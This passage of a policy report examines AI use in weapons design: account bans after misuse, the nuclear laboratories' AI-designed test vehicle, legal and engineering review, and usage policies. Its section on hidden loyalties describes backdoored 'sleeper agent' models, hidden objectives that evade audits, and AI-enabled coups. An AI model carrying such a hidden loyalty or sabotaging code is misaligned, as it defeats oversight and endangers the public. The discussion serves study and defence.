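The six cases are decent evidence that Claude was useful to people who already had engineering skill, hardware or an employer in the arms business. They relied on it for months and went to some trouble to keep using it. None of the cases shows a beginner getting from an idea to a weapon.

### What the bans stopped

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the users. The Yemeni cell had used Claude to write and review code and to get advice after the failed test. The ban ended its access through those accounts before it had fixed its rocket.

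But the bans came after much of the work was done. The Yemeni cell had already fired its rocket, the electronic-warfare suite had reached its twelfth version, and the Russian swarm code was running on circuit boards. Closing an account doesn't delete files from the user's computer, so the Yemeni cell kept its simulation toolkit, which works offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The cell can still test changes to its guidance code, although a person or another AI model will have to write them.

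The Chinese electronic-warfare researcher depended even less on Anthropic, having connected the suite to a model on an internal network. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a similar surveillance case, in which a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant had no effect on it.

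A banned team can also switch to an open-weight model. Judging by Kimi K3's results in the drone tests, the team would probably lose little performance on the easier parts of the software and much more on the hardest parts.

Banned users may also try to come back, so in the procurement and microwave cases Anthropic added monitoring to catch new or related accounts. The Russian drone team would have been hard to recognise from most of its accounts, because eight of the nine that Anthropic found had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers meant to block weapons requests as they arrive, before any code is written.

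A ban also deprives investigators of information. The Yemeni cell's use of Claude showed Anthropic some of what the cell was building, and its questions after the rocket test suggested that the test had failed. Anthropic passed information about the threat to public and private partners, but it could no longer follow the cell's progress through Claude once the cell moved to its own tools.

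## How do armed forces and arms makers use AI in design?

A government laboratory doesn't have to disguise its projects, as the people whom Anthropic banned did, because it can license a commercial model and run it on its own classified computers. The best-documented example is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that the US nuclear weapons laboratories designed with AI and flew in May 2026. It carries sensors that record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target, but is not itself a weapon.

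### AI at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

In May 2025, OpenAI staff carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory under armed escort, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer it shares with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August, Venado was running OpenAI's models on a classified network. The three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which listed research on ageing plutonium among the computer's uses (NNSA, 2025).

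The US has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so its weapons scientists rely on simulations and on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox he hopes AI might help find an explosive that is harder to set off by accident, or components that are cheaper and safer to make.

OpenAI and the government describe the purpose of this work differently. OpenAI says in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that the laboratories' nuclear programme is about reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and it promises a selective review of proposed uses. Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, writes more bluntly in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories will use the Genesis Mission, a White House programme linking their supercomputers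 with AI, to improve warhead designs and speed up production. Seven of the 26 challenges that the Energy Department set for the mission focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

Aires Tide was the programme's first demonstration. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* reports that the engineers connected AI to their simulation software and that their tools included an OpenAI model. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without heating up in flight. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several designs. It also helped decide the vehicle's internal shape and where to put components such as sensors, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. People set the goals, judged the options, 3D-printed the body in seven pieces and assembled it.

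The engineers then dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah, and recovered one. NNSA (2026) called both flights successful. A balloon drop is far slower and cooler than a warhead's fall from space, so the flights are weak evidence that the AI got the heat protection right. The 11-foot-tall full-size vehicle went on public display in Washington. The laboratories say Aires Tide is a demonstration and that they don't intend to produce it.

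NNSA says the vehicle cost a fifteenth as much as it would have with traditional manufacturing and took a seventh of the time. Sandia says the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is slightly less than five times faster. The two time estimates may cover different stages. Neither organization separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which removed much of the tooling and waiting, so the savings can't be attributed to AI alone.

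Williams argues that an outsider couldn't simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon. The laboratories' model has safeguards configured for national security work, and its answers stay on computers cut off from the internet. That isolation protects the laboratories' secrets, but it doesn't limit what someone could design with a different model.

The weapons laboratories are also automating more of the design process in fusion research, where scientists squeeze a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The physics is relevant to both power stations and thermonuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes AI agents that set up, run and analyse simulations, then use the results to train an emulator, a faster program that approximates the simulations. In a follow-up, Fernandez-Godino, Nissen and colleagues (2026) divide the work among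 three agents. One manages the simulations, another builds the geometry, and a third studies the outcomes and proposes new designs. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its own agent, URSA, can find a promising capsule with fewer simulations than the thousands traditionally needed. All these designs exist only in simulation.

### Military research and commercial design software

Military interest in automated design is older than chatbots. DARPA's Symbiotic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems programme paid researchers to develop AI that could propose complete vehicles, including their shape, motors, batteries and controls. *AircraftVerse* (Cobb and colleagues, 2023), a product of the programme, presents more than 27,000 computer-generated drone designs with their simulated performance. Other researchers can use the collection to train a model that predicts how a new drone will fly. Cobb and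 colleagues chose the available components and wrote the rules for combining them, and software followed those rules to generate the designs. Simulators then scored the designs, most of which were never built.

Some companies have tested what their software designed. LEAP 71, an engineering firm in Dubai, used a program called Noyron to design a small kerosene rocket engine, which a partner 3D-printed in copper. The engine fired successfully on a British test stand in June 2024. LEAP 71 said the design took less than two weeks. Noyron uses rules and formulas that its engineers wrote from their knowledge of rocket engines, so they deserve much of the credit for the working engine. It is not a language model. The company sells to the space industry, but missiles also need engines.

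In October 2025, the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the software firm Luminary announced an AI model for spacecraft propulsion. They trained it on physics simulations so that engineers could compare many possible designs without running a full simulation of each. People still have to choose a design, build it and fire it.

Companies also use software to design aircraft bodies. Aerospace Testing International compares Aires Tide with a large 3D-printed fuselage from the Swedish arms maker Saab and the American company Divergent, whose software works out the shape of load-bearing parts. Saab reported in 2025 that the fuselage had passed a load test on the ground. Much less information is public about missiles, and what companies publish is mostly about their successes.

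### Legal review under Article 36

A weapon that an armed force designs lawfully may still be unlawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check for this. The article does not mention who or what designed the weapon.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China and the UK. The US, Israel, India and Pakistan have not, although the US has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974. The Article 36 duty to review new weapons falls on states, not companies or armed groups. The Russian freelancers who used Claude to build a drone swarm therefore had no such duty, but Russia would have had to review the swarm before adopting it. The UK and France joined on the understanding that the Protocol's new rules don't cover nuclear weapons.

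The duty to review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. Because it begins at the study stage, a state shouldn't wait for a finished prototype. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which published a guide to these reviews in 2006, advises states to repeat the review when they modify a weapon in a way that changes its effects. It also says that a state buying a weapon abroad should carry out its own review instead of relying on the seller's.

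Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons, biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. If none does, they apply the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if by its nature it causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects. The Protocol also forbids weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Reviewers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, because a soldier can misuse almost any weapon.

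An Article 36 review determines whether the law would forbid using the weapon "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve it with limits, such as a ban on its use in towns. No outside body checks the result, and states don't have to publish it. The ICRC has found that only a few states are known to have a regular review procedure.

The legal test for a weapon stays the same when an AI system designs it, but the evidence may be worse. A reviewer would normally ask the engineers how a warhead breaks up or what a drone does when its camera fails. If a model chose the shape or wrote the code, the engineers may know only that the design performed well in simulation. The reviewer then has to ask for physical tests or for a simpler design that somebody can explain.

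Faster design can also make legal review harder. A legal office used to reviewing one new design every few years may struggle with a team that produces one every five months and changes the software in between. It would be impractical to review every change but nearly meaningless to review only the first version. A workable compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance and require a new review for anything outside it, such as a new type of target or a larger explosive charge.

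Code that chooses targets needs the closest scrutiny because it, rather than a person, determines whom the weapon attacks. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for a legal review before development and another before troops receive the weapon. These reviews depend on what the weapon can do without an operator, so a missile with an AI-designed engine would not need them if a human chose each target.

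### Engineering verification

Lawyers can only review the weapon that engineers describe to them, so someone has to check that the description is accurate. Engineers divide this work into verification, which means checking that a product meets its written requirements, and validation, which means checking that those requirements describe what the user needs.

A requirement should be specific enough to test, such as that a drone must turn back if it loses its satellite signal for ten seconds. "Must be reliable" would be too vague. Traceability means keeping a record that links the ten-second rule to the code that implements it, the test of that code, and the result. An inspector can follow these links from the requirement to find out whether anyone tested it, or from a line of code to find out why it exists. DO-178C, the standard that civil aviation authorities accept for aircraft software,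 requires such records, and military programmes often use it too.

Tracing backwards is especially useful with AI-written code, because models sometimes add functions nobody asked for. Code that serves no requirement is also where someone would look for a back door. But tracing would not reveal a subtle flaw in the code that turns the drone back, because that code would still trace to the ten-second rule. Only a test or a careful reader would find the flaw.

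Independent testing is meant to catch such flaws, but it works only if the tester makes different mistakes from the designer, which is hard to arrange. In a 1986 study, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have with unrelated errors. Two copies of the same AI model have far more in common than two students, so having one copy review code that another wrote, as the Yemeni rocket cell did, is a weak check.

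US law also requires ordinary troops to test a major weapons system under realistic conditions, largely without the manufacturer's staff, before it can go into full production. For a missile or a drone, such a trial can expose errors that every simulation shared. An equivalent trial of a nuclear warhead would break the testing moratorium, so an AI-proposed change to a warhead would have to rest on computer models, laboratory experiments and old test data. That is a good reason to be much slower to accept one.

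These checks also need people who can judge the AI's output for themselves. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox it was surprising how fast people became dependent on the new model. Junior scientists used to learn by doing the routine work that AI now does, and a laboratory that stops training them may eventually have nobody who can tell whether a plausible design is good.

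### Designs that pass the test without meeting the need

An AI system can produce a bad design without any ill intent. In a mild case, one version of GPT-6 Astra's stent reduced the strain but was harder to squeeze onto its balloon.

Adrian Thompson found a stranger case in the 1990s while using simulated evolution to design a circuit that told two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it relied on parts of the chip that had no normal connection to the output, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it elsewhere on the chip. Its design depended on physical quirks of one piece of silicon. Thompson's test rewarded only telling the tones apart, so the process did not select for circuits that would work anywhere else.

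Trying more designs makes one kind of error worse. Suppose a team simulates n designs that are in truth equally good, and the simulator misjudges each by a random, independent error with standard deviation σ. The team picks the design with the highest score. On average, that score will be too high by

bias = σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten designs m is about 1.5, and for 1,000 it is about 3.2. If σ is 5%, the winner of ten looks roughly 8% better than it is, and the winner of 1,000 looks roughly 16% better. The team has found nothing but the simulator's most flattering mistake. Real designs do differ in quality, so a wide search usually finds some true improvement as well, but the team can't tell how much until it tests the winner in some other way. An AI system that makes simulation cheap therefore makes physical testing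 more important.

### Hidden flaws and loyalties

It would be more alarming if somebody deliberately made the designing system disloyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could help a small group seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems take over enough of their work, whoever secretly controls those systems no longer needs to persuade these people.

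Davidson and colleagues argue that someone with access to a model's training, perhaps a company executive, could give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests, so the armed forces would adopt it. It would then help write the software for drones or command systems, or train the next generation of models, and pass the loyalty on. The hidden control would do nothing until its owner needed it. They are most worried about a future in which AI does most of the research and development, because few people would then be reading the code.

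Experiments have demonstrated parts of this chain. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a secret aim in a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An armed force that buys AI as a service has the same limited access as the fourth team.

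People have also hidden flaws in government equipment without using AI. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and rigged the encryption machines it sold to other governments. Although many of the buyers had their own experts, the Germans stayed in the scheme into the 1990s and the Americans continued it for longer.

No public evidence shows an AI system inserting a secret loyalty into a military system. In the experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, in models that were not designing weapons. A real plot would also have to survive code review, tracing and field trials, and a loyalty that works in many unforeseen situations is harder to instil than a flaw triggered by a date. But the experiments show that normal behaviour in tests is poor evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. It is therefore sensible to inspect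 the training as well as the product, and to avoid letting one supplier's model both write and approve the code.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government invoked a related fear against Anthropic, that a supplier might interfere with its own product. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dispute was not about weapons design, and neither ban covers an engineer who asks Claude to help design a missile part.

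The Pentagon wanted a contract term much broader than the two bans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. That wording would also stop a company from refusing lawful design work. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

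The department based its case partly on what Anthropic might do later. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company could change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and doubted whether the software would keep working. Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

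Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under two different laws, and the results conflict in practice. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not punish the company more widely for saying no.

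On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they didn't matter. A supplier that shapes what its product will refuse to do can pose a risk under that law, even if it does so openly. The judges gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch, because the department would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train.

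Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her objection also applies to a company that refuses to let its model design a particular weapon. Government and supplier can reach a different arrangement, as at the nuclear laboratories, where the licensed model runs with safeguards adapted to the work.

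On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court rehears the case, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

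## What are the arguments for and against letting AI design weapons?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the terms on which a military may use a model. A more basic disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to get weapon designs from an AI system. Some people want nobody to have this ability, while others would reserve it for governments under legal oversight. A third group thinks models can stay open if the state polices what people do with them. A fourth expects the ability to spread whatever anyone does, and would put the effort into defence. Few of these people write about design itself. Most have in mind weapons of mass destruction or weapons that choose their own targets, so not all their arguments apply to AI weapon design.

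### A ban for everyone

The closest thing to a complete ban is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found the dialogues, recalls proposing a rule for programmers: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." Neither rule would prohibit using AI to design an ordinary guided missile.

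Supporters of a ban argue that some weapons are so destructive that nothing could justify making them easier to design. They also assume that a model that helps one user will eventually help others, because someone may steal or release it. With a ban, no one has to decide which customers to trust.

The phrase "substantially increase" limits the IDAIS rule to uplift, so a model that repeats a textbook wouldn't break it. But "actors" presumably includes governments. On a literal reading, the US nuclear laboratories would break the rule if AI greatly improved their warhead designs, which is roughly what Williams hopes will happen.

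A country that bans AI from designing weapons while its rivals don't gives them an advantage. Verification would also be very hard, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the guidance code. Supporters of a ban can reply that states have renounced whole classes of weapons before, in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention and then ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat. According to Anthropic, most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

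Negotiations on the narrower question of autonomous weapons have also gone badly. *A Surprising Alliance* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article in the Israeli outlet ynet, relays a Washington Post report that the US and Russia, during 15 hours of closed talks in Geneva, tried to delete requirements that a human approve each attack and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Governments that resist those limits on using weapons are unlikely to accept a ban on designing them with AI. A ban therefore makes more sense as a rule about what companies offer the public than as an agreement between rival militaries.

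### Reserving the ability for states

The argument for letting governments use AI to design weapons is mostly about deterrence and the fear of falling behind. Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, would profit if governments accepted this argument. In April 2026 it published a 22-point manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises the company's claims that the atomic age is ending, that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI, and that America's adversaries won't pause to debate the matter. In *The technological republic in brief*, the company says the remaining question about AI weapons is "who will build them and for what purpose".

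Deterrence is the weaker part of this case. A weapon deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it works, so a secret improvement in guidance software doesn't deter anyone. The fear of falling behind is easier to defend. Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite signals, so a drone's software can go out of date during the war, and the side that rewrites it faster gains an advantage. Hartung (2025), a longtime critic of US military spending, answers Karp that a country's common purpose shouldn't be a supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines. That moral objection doesn't address how a government under attack should deal with the jamming.

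The argument for keeping the ability from everyone else is that it could make weapons cheaper. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an AI safety forum, divides the cost of a weapon into expertise and physical materials. AI reduces the cost of expertise, and the price of any given level of AI ability tends to fall. Free expert help would make a weapon ten times cheaper if expertise were 90% of its cost, but only 10% cheaper if expertise were 10%. The essay puts biological weapons near the first case and nuclear weapons near the second, since uranium enrichment stays expensive however good the advice is.

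The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but it grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and its work on botulinum toxin also failed. The essay attributes the failures to poor understanding, but according to its footnote, the cult had earlier made military-grade sarin, then destroyed the plant after a spill because its leaders feared the police. It made the weaker batch for the subway in a hurry at a backup laboratory. So although ignorance stopped the anthrax effort, fear of detection seems to have limited the sarin more than ignorance did.

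*AI and Cheap Weapons* recommends that governments require screening of new models, control their export and secure them against theft, so that only governments have weapons capabilities. But this could leave those capabilities with repressive governments. Anthropic quotes its chief executive as writing that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. Democratic governments can also use weapons against their own people, a fear Davidson and colleagues raise in discussing coups.

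Defenders of this position usually answer that legislatures, courts and weapons reviews will restrain a democratic government. Much of that restraint is weak in practice, since no outside body checks an Article 36 review. They have good reasons for keeping the ability away from a cult, but much weaker ones for trusting whichever state has it.

### Arms races and the decision to go to war

Even trustworthy governments might go to war more often if their weapons could fight without soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a government that risks few of its own people meets less opposition at home, so it can attack a weaker country more easily. The defenders can't put pressure on the attacker by killing its soldiers, so they may turn to terrorism or assassination. They also argue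 that small clashes between equally powerful countries become easier to start, and that some escalate.

One argument against autonomous weapons is that they could make wars more frequent by reducing the number of soldiers a state loses, even if they kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. This danger grows as the weapons improve. If they halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half, though nobody knows the real figures. The war in Ukraine is a partial counterexample, because both sides fly huge numbers of drones and have still lost enormous numbers of soldiers. The argument better fits a strong state attacking a weak one.

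The argument about keeping soldiers out of combat applies only in part to AI design. Software that replaces a pilot keeps the pilot at home, but a gun crew still has to fire a shell that a model designed. AI design is more directly linked to arms races. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that governments can't tell how good AI weapons are, so they may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. Rivals then respond in kind, and may even look for a conflict in which to test what they have built. AI design would add to the uncertainty, because satellites can photograph a missile factory but can't show how quickly engineers revise code.

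Palantir's claim that adversaries won't pause is a fair answer to calls for one country to stop alone. But it doesn't rule out limits that bind both sides, and each side can use it to justify its own next step. The 2025 paper, whose authors include a scholar at the US Army War College, seeks a limit that armies might accept. It proposes extra oversight for weapons that both need modern machine learning to function and use it to help decide or advise on the use of lethal force.

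The proposal would not cover many AI-designed weapons. In Anthropic's strike test, the models wrote conventional tracking code, and none used a trained image-recognition program. A drone running that code would contain no machine learning, even though an AI system had written all the code that steered it.

### Open access and policed uses

Simmons-Edler and colleagues are much less worried about access to AI. In 2024 they called restrictions on AI hardware and software futile, because they expected autonomous weapons to spread everywhere. They would regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets, but not general models. The premises are that civilians need the same abilities, that harm comes from how people use them, and that a government can find and punish harmful use.

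Broad refusals can block a lot of civilian work, because weapons requests are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for flight code is for a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 weapons requests and 9,999 innocent ones, or about 105 innocent requests for each weapons request. A real classifier might do far better or worse, but at any given error rates, this ratio rises as misuse becomes rarer.

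Restrictions also hurt small users more than large ones. A large aerospace company can hire more engineers or negotiate special access, while a student or a two-person surveying firm may have to go without. Biologists already lose some help, since Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on its stronger models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will go further and limit what AI researchers may publish or where they may travel.

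Policing the use may start too late. Each of the Moscow procurement manager's enquiries looked ordinary, and with a contagious disease the first visible use could be the outbreak. Defenders of open access can reply that police don't have to wait for an attack, because people who build weapons also buy materials, test things and talk. Aum's leaders destroyed a working plant because they expected the police to intervene. But this depends on a state that wants to stop the weapon. If Volz is right about the Houthis, they controlled both the police and the rockets in northern Yemen.

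### Defence against weapons that will spread anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, extend the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would place the main defences outside the model, because a model writing a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They also think that attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few controls that may fail. For weapons, their approach means funding vaccines, disease monitoring, protection for power stations and ways to stop drones.

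Anthropic agrees with part of this view. It asks policymakers to consider measures that would make society more resilient as these abilities spread. It also argues that using imperfect classifiers is better than doing nothing.

Defence can be expensive. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Russian drones knocked out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week, although only about a fifth of them got through. At that rate, an attacker needs 100 drones for 20 hits. If a better defence lets only one in ten through, the attacker needs 200, but the improvement helps only if it costs less than the extra 100 drones. Anthropic admits that nobody yet knows whether AI can favour defenders in physical security as it sometimes does in computer security.

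Still, a defence against drones works regardless of who designed them or which model they used. Building defences also gives access controls a more modest purpose, since a control that fails after two years may still be worth having if people spend those years building defences. The two policies therefore compete for money more than they conflict in principle.

### Is the information available anyway?

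A common argument against refusing to give out weapons information is that a determined person could find it elsewhere, so refusing achieves nothing. Clive Robinson's remark that undergraduates could guide a rocket with a phone is one version of this. US export law has its own tests for what is available abroad, but the moral argument holds only if the information is public, the person can find and understand it, and having it is enough to finish the design.

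For conventional weapons, the first is often true and the last usually isn't. Somebody can look up how a drone holds its course, but they won't find a web page that explains why their particular drone veered off it. An adviser can look at the flight log, suggest likely faults, propose a test and interpret the result.

The drone tests offer some evidence that this help matters more than the facts do. Anthropic reports that every model began the strike test with much the same basic method. Sonnet 5 often failed because it couldn't get the method to work. Opus 5 was the only model to write a small simulation of the drone and try its code there before using a launch. The models differed much less in their starting idea than in their skill at correcting mistakes, though that doesn't show how much a beginner would gain.

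Even a good adviser can only help with problems people tell it about. Aum Shinrikyo's members didn't know that their anthrax was harmless, so they might never have asked for help with it.

A better version of the argument is that the adviser is available anyway, in the form of an open-weight model. Whether refusal still helps then depends on the gap between the two:

attacks prevented = N × (s₁ − s₂)

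Refusing malicious users prevents N(s₁ − s₂) attacks, where N is the number of malicious users the company refuses, s₁ is the share who would have succeeded with its model, and s₂ is the share who succeed with the next best alternative. If the company refuses 100 such users, of whom 10 would have succeeded with its model and 6 succeed with an open-weight one, it prevents four attacks rather than ten. If the open-weight model improves until 9 succeed, it prevents one. The formula leaves out two effects of refusal: it can delay attackers, which can be valuable, and the company can no longer see what users do once they go elsewhere.

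Restrictions had different effects in two of Anthropic's biological cases. In one, a reseller passed virologists' refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model, and the virologists continued their research. In the other, classifiers kept a bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

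A trial could settle much of this without anyone building a weapon. Researchers could hide a fault in a survey drone, then ask beginners and trained engineers to make it hold its line in wind. Some participants would have a search engine and free software, some would also have an open-weight model, and some would have a leading closed model instead. The researchers would count how many drones flew properly in each group. If all three groups did equally well, the information would be available without AI, at least for this kind of work. If the two groups with models did equally well and beat the group without one, AI advice would make a difference, but one company's refusal to give it would achieve little. If the group with the closed model did best, refusal by that model's developer would be useful for as long as the lead lasted. No developer seems to have published such a trial for drones,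 although it would be fairly cheap.

### Companies or elected governments

A company can reasonably decline work that its staff find wrong. Google did so in 2018, when it let its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme, lapse after employees protested. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Palantir then took on the work, so Google's withdrawal didn't change what the military could do.

But if only one company has a model good enough for a task, its terms of service work as national policy, and voters can't remove its executives. Boulanin and colleagues also doubt that companies can manage the risk alone, because a careful firm can lose business to a careless one. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. The researchers want governments to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally.

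Elected governments have the better claim to decide, but only if they do so through law. Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, writes that the US government has largely abdicated its role in AI safeguards. She describes Pope Leo XIV's call for citizens, AI builders, governments and international bodies to share decisions that would otherwise fall to a technological elite. Legislatures could sensibly set out what every supplier must refuse and leave each company free to refuse more. If a company refuses to design a lawful weapon, the government can hire another supplier or use its own engineers. This works less well when there is no other supplier, which is when a government will be most tempted to force the company to comply.

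### Should the answer depend on the weapon?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear-weapon states, so SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, oversimplifies the status of nuclear weapons when it groups all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as "prohibited".

| Weapon | Harm from one success | Lawful military use | Signs before an attack |
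|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Possibly millions of deaths, if it spreads | None | Few, since the work resembles medical research |
| Chemical | Usually local | None | Purchases of controlled ingredients |
| Radiological | Local contamination | None in practice, though no treaty bans them specifically | Missing radioactive material |
| Nuclear | A city | Disputed | Large plants and rare materials |
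| Missiles | Usually a building or a few | Yes | Engine tests and launches |
| Small armed drones | Usually a vehicle or a few people | Yes | Few, since the parts are common |

The case for refusal is strongest for biological weapons, because no army may lawfully have them, an attack may come without warning, and a single successful one could be catastrophic. Refusal also deprives vaccine researchers of help, which is a reason to check scientists' identities rather than to drop the restriction. Helping a hobbyist who has no enriched uranium with a nuclear design matters less than helping a state that has some.

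Conventional weapons cause nearly all deaths in war, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the minor problem. A thousand drone attacks that kill ten people each cause 10,000 deaths, which is also the expected toll of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a plague that kills ten million. But after the first few drone attacks, people can change the law, guard likely targets and catch some of the attackers. People may not get that chance with a plague, which justifies stricter rules for biological weapons even where the expected number of deaths is the same. By the same reasoning, a drone swarm that could kill thousands of people in one attack should be treated as a weapon of mass destruction, whatever its legal category.

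Agreement is also easier to reach on biological risks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes Chinese and Western scientists calling on states to recognise a common threat from biological misuse and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, report that more than 100 experts met in California in April to discuss biological and nuclear weapons. Agreement on missiles and drones is harder because most governments want them. A blanket refusal to help design them would turn away lawful armies as well as rocket cells, so suppliers have to tell these customers apart.

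## How do AI companies decide who may use design abilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid ordinary customers from using their models to design weapons, but both can exempt approved customers, mainly governments. To enforce the ban, their software and staff have to distinguish violators from a far larger number of engineers doing civilian work.

### What the usage policies ban

The most detailed ban is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Users may not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". They also may not write software for targeting or fire control, or put weapons on drones and other vehicles. A separate clause bans work on CBRN weapons, explosives and the means of delivering them. Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and says they draw on weapons misuse it saw during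 the past year. The Yemeni rocket cell and the Russian drone team both did work that the current wording explicitly bans.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, cover weapons in a single line, which bars customers from using OpenAI's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same wording.

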